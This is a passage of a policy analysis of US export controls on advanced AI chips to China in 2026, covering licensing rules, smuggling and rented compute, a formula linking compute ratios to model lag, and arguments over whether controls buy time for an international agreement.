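The number of chips licensed for China is a poor measure of how many it received. The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Almost none had arrived by July.

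### The rules in force in December 2026

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Like the MTOPS ratings of the 1990s, TPP comes from the chip's specifications. An H200 has a TPP of about 16,000.

BIS reviews licences for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 case by case, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra, and Nvidia's most advanced chips remain off limits. Case-by-case review applies only to shipments from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences to send the same chips to China from a third country or to move them within China (Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026)).

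Since 19 November 2026 the rules have also covered renting access to chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is about 750 H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Data centres that pool their work count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between sites. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

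The rule exempts computing used only for recommender systems, the software that suggests videos or products. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that suppliers now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some American and pre-approved buyers. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

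BIS now claims that much of this was already illegal because the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. Chinese companies rented chips on a large scale between 2023 and 2026, so the denial of rented computing is better dated from 2026, even though BIS's reading would put it in 2023.

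BIS's announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The Defense and Commerce Departments also disagreed over personal computers in the 1980s.

### Chips made, smuggled and rented

Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If he was right, Washington approved more than four times as many foreign chips in the six months to May 2026 as Huawei made in all of 2025. But Kessler was defending the controls, and Huawei's output has probably risen since.

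The number of usable AI chips China can make depends on its supply of memory and the share of its processors that work, as well as on how many processors it produces. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly, and American rules restrict that too. SMIC, which makes advanced chips without EUV machines, reportedly discards more than half of the chips it makes at its finest scale.

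The Chinese company Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026). This is a first demonstration that Chinese developers can work without American chips, but it doesn't show that China can make enough chips for all its developers and their users.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 is ambiguous evidence. A government with plenty of good domestic chips would not need to admit 600,000 foreign ones, but one short of chips might also keep them out, accepting a shortage now to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers. Engadget also reports that Chinese officials feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through American territory.

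Smuggling estimates have to start from the cases that investigators found. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to *Nvidia CEO Admits Some Chips Were Diverted to China* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That is about as much as Nvidia's licensed sales to China in a full quarter, though the value of a server includes more than its AI chips. Since 2024, US officials have also investigated Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department blacklisted it in November 2026 (Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*).

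Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that smugglers were diverting chips to China. On 1 December 2026 he conceded under oath that they had diverted some, according to the lawmaker Gregory Meeks, quoted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang reverses stance, concedes chip diversion to China*. Neither his admission nor the prosecutions show how many chips were diverted in total.

Renting is easier to estimate because much of it was done openly. After the controls began, Southeast Asian countries moved up the list of importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese companies. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, the historian Chris Miller mentions a reported $1.2 billion contract between Tencent and a data centre in Japan. He cites estimates that remote access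 supplies a fifth of Chinese technology companies' AI computing power and could have supplied a third in 2027.

China's share of the world's AI compute is harder to determine. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced models. The United States would have eight times as much as China if the split were 80 to 10, but only twice as much if it were 60 to 30.

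### Why a gap between models is not a gap in chips

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind closed ones. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, so this estimate measures the gap between the countries, but only indirectly. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

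A gap in months can understate the difference in ability. That July the institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 recent flaws in software that runs code inside web browsers. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open model. But it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best closed models achieved on about 20 of the flaws. The testers also built a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. The strongest closed models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 did so in one.

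The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would not get the same performance from them.

How far Chinese models trail the best ones, in months or in test scores, does not show how far China's chips are behind. A Chinese company can train a model on rented Nvidia chips, as ByteDance and Alibaba have reportedly done, so the result reflects American hardware. It can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a shortcut called distillation. Or it can devote most of its computing power to one large training run and have little left to serve users, so a country could match the best model but offer it to far fewer people. Release dates can also distort the comparison, because a closed model may exist for months before outsiders can test it.

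The gap between the chips themselves is longer. The H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip when Washington approved it, and Beijing let in the first significant deliveries more than half a year later. A buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, but this takes more electricity and more connections between chips.

### Which older technologies AI chips resemble

AI chips resemble several older technologies because a rival could want to make the chips, use them, or just have the models trained on them.

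| What the rival wants | What matters | Closest older case | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make AI chips | know-how, volume, foreign machines | fighter engines | China's WS-10 became reliable about 30 years after the 1989 embargo |
| To use AI chips | small, sold commercially, easy to rent | computers | the US licence limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years |
| To have a trained model | weights are a file that anyone can copy | encryption software | the US removed its restrictions in 1999 |

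In the sixteen cases, the median wait was 20 years for items that required a lot of know-how and 4 years for items with a large civilian market. AI chips have both features, so those medians can't be used to forecast the wait for them.

CoCom probably controlled supercomputers, which were hard to hide, better than small computers. AI chips are small and easy to hide, but training a large model takes thousands of them working closely together in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists ways to detect such sites, including power meters and infrared images of their heat. Smuggled chips scattered among many buyers are therefore less useful for training than the same number in one place. The November rule follows the same logic by regulating what a data centre provides.

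Some developers are learning to spread training over several sites, which would weaken this advantage. Ansari also notes that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among others. BIS counts linked data centres together, but it would struggle to notice one customer renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies.

Trained models are the hardest to withhold, at least once a developer has published the weights. The 2025 Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models, and BIS removed that control in November 2026. If a developer keeps the weights and only lets customers query the model, a government can still cut off access. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic, an American AI developer, to get a licence before offering its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from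 American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

### How far behind a tenth of the compute puts a rival

Suppose that the leader's largest training run grows fivefold every year and that a rival can use a tenth as much compute. A year ago the leader's largest run was a fifth of its present size, and two years ago it was a twenty-fifth. The rival's run matches the leader's from somewhere between those dates. To find when, divide the logarithm of the compute ratio by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

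lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

For a ratio of 10 and fivefold growth a year, this gives 1 ÷ 0.699, or about 1.4 years. Fivefold may be slightly too high. Ansari cites research that found the compute for the largest training runs doubled about every six months, or grew fourfold a year. The same research found that compute grew 350 million times over 13 years, or about 4.5-fold a year.

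| Leader's compute as a multiple of the rival's | Threefold growth | Fourfold growth | Fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |
| 5 | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 1.0 year |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 30 | 3.1 years | 2.5 years | 2.1 years |

The lag grows more slowly than the ratio. At fivefold annual growth, cutting a rival from a tenth of the leader's compute to a thirtieth adds only about eight months. Faster growth shortens the lag, because the leader was at the rival's present level more recently. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, perhaps because money or electricity ran short, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 5.7 years behind.

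These figures assume that both sides grow at the same rate. If the leader grew fivefold a year and the rival threefold, the ratio would rise from 10 to 46 over three years, and the lag from 1.4 to 2.4 years.

We can use the same formula for the new limits on renting. If a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute rented a fifth of its own compute and lost access to it, the leader's advantage would rise from 10 times to 12.5 times, and the rival's lag would grow by less than two months. Losing a third of its compute would add about three months. We assume here that the rival's largest training run uses a fixed share of its total compute. The effect would be larger for a company that did its biggest runs on rented chips and smaller for one that could switch to Chinese chips.

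Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, but they help the rival catch up only if it invents something the leader lacks or if the leader has run out of uses for its extra compute. If only the rival could do the same training with a third of the compute, the effective ratio would fall from 10 to 3.3 and the lag to nine months. The ratio and the lag would not change if both sides had the method.

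A rival that instead distills a stronger model has to wait until that model is available, but then needs much less compute than the leader did. Its lag then depends mainly on how long copying takes and hardly at all on the compute ratio. A rival can stay close behind this way, but it cannot take the lead.

The model gap of four to seven months fits this. If compute grows fivefold a year, a lag that long corresponds to a compute ratio of 1.7 to 2.6. If the true ratio were 10, Chinese developers must have made up a factor of roughly four to six through algorithms, copying, or spending more of their compute on training. The estimate is rough because the testers measured skill at particular tasks, while the formula covers only compute, but it shows how a shortage of chips can leave only a small gap between models.

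### The case that controls buy useful time

Chris Miller argues that the 2022 decision "now looks prescient". In the four years since, he writes, technology companies have spent billions on American-designed chips, and American companies lead the industry partly because of their privileged access to them. He expects the limits on renting to make China's shortage worse. Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres supports his argument, since they would hardly have signed billion-dollar contracts abroad if domestic chips had been good enough and plentiful.

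Supporters of the controls think a lead of a year or two could be decisive, though it is much shorter than India's 20-year wait for a rocket engine. According to Brookings, the reasoning behind the stricter rules of 2023 and 2025 was that if the United States could hold China back for a few years, American companies would be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, and the United States would gain a permanent advantage.

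The main question is whether a short lead can become a lasting one. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from getting one. Supporters of chip controls can reply that the bomb did not help anyone design better bombs, whereas a very capable AI system could speed up AI research and widen the lead while it lasted. The measured gap between models has not yet grown that way, but it could be misleading if developers kept their strongest systems unreleased.

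On this view, an agreement among the few governments whose companies can train the most capable models is easiest to reach while the controls work, because Washington could offer chips in return for limits on how China uses them. China would have less reason to accept as its factories learned to make enough advanced chips, which forecasters expect in the mid-2030s for the 7 nm generation and the late 2030s for the 5 nm one. But the United States has the least reason to accept limits of its own while it is ahead, so the controls could also make it reluctant to negotiate.

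Renting could have provided similar leverage for longer. Miller mentions analysts who thought China might become dependent on rented chips. A government can cut off access to those, but it can't recall chips that have been sold. The November rule gave up some of that future leverage to make the shortage worse now.

### The case that controls build the competitor

Lewis, the technology policy specialist whose CEPA article covered satellites and encryption, thinks AI chips will follow the same pattern. He writes that after Washington refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built its own industry and now sells cheaper ones, and that tighter rules on machine tools after the Soviet submarine affair drove American toolmakers out of business. The United States hoped for decades to keep China two generations behind in computer chips, he writes, but China is now the world's third-largest chip producer.

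Drones are a weak comparison because building one doesn't require an EUV machine. A third-place ranking across all chips is also weak evidence about the most advanced ones. Lewis's argument about customers is stronger. The restrictions gave Chinese chipmakers, like China's toolmakers, buyers who had preferred foreign products, and Beijing has since protected that market by restricting H200 imports.

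That protection also counts against the usual conclusion from this argument, that Washington should sell more. Huang lobbied for H200 sales, arguing that keeping American firms out would help their Chinese competitors. When Washington agreed, Beijing held most of the chips at the border. Lifting part of the ban did not stop China's drive for self-sufficiency, whatever started it. Supporters of sales could reply that the change came three years too late, after Chinese companies had learned not to rely on American suppliers.

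If Lewis is right, the United States will lose its leverage sooner, and an agreement would have to include China as an equal. Such an agreement could still happen. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s because it too wanted few countries to have the bomb. The number of countries with advanced chips could stay small for a long time, since most lack the know-how to make them. The larger risk would be China selling its chips freely to other countries, as it sold missiles to Pakistan from outside the missile cartel.

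### The case that it depends on how soon powerful AI arrives

In a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked whether AI progress would accelerate towards superintelligence or "plateau for an extended period". By Brookings' account, they argued that much of chip policy depends on the answer. If superintelligence is achievable, rivals would struggle to copy it quickly, and with China racing to build it, the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability". Sullivan clearly thinks the danger is real enough to act on, since he called the decision to sell H200s "nuts".

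In February 2026, Brookings agreed that this was the right question but gave the opposite answer. It argued that making models larger had "hit a wall", that leading models were becoming hard to tell apart, and that future gains would come from useful applications. On that view, strict controls would shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese suppliers replace them, without protecting any decisive lead.

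Evidence since then suggests that progress has not plateaued, at least in cyber skills. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, over 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it. By July the strongest closed models could usually finish the 20-hour network attack that Kimi K3 completed once. This weakens Brookings's case, which was based on progress having slowed, though rapid progress at hacking does not prove that superintelligence is near.

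In a plateau, spending on training would probably grow more slowly, so by the compute-lag formula a given shortfall in compute would put China more years behind. Those years would matter less if little changed during them. If progress stayed fast, the lag would be short, but each month of it could matter a great deal.

The chance of an agreement also depends on when very powerful AI arrives. If it arrives within a few years, roughly the governments and companies that have the chips now will have it, and any agreement has to come before one of them thinks it can win outright. If it takes until the late 2030s, the chip controls will probably have lost much of their effect, and an agreement would have to rest on something other than China's need for foreign chips.

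### Time to build the means of checking

An agreement to limit training also needs a way to check that others are complying. Ansari assessed 20 hardware methods for monitoring or restricting AI compute and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as meters built into the chips, were the least developed. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, which adds up to five and a half to eight years.

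If the work began in January 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then Chinese factories may be making 7 nm chips at scale on Chinese machines, and those chips would have no meters unless Beijing agreed to them. Ansari warns that the period in which so few companies make advanced chips is about as long as the preparation would take.

A government that expects powerful AI sooner would have to rely on cruder methods. Ansari rates several as usable now, including electricity monitoring and the billing and usage records that cloud companies already keep for their own business. Electricity monitoring can find large sites but cannot by itself tell AI training from other heavy computing. Cloud records cover rented chips but not those that a company or government runs in its own buildings, so restricting China's access to foreign data centres may also leave outsiders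 with less information about what it trains.
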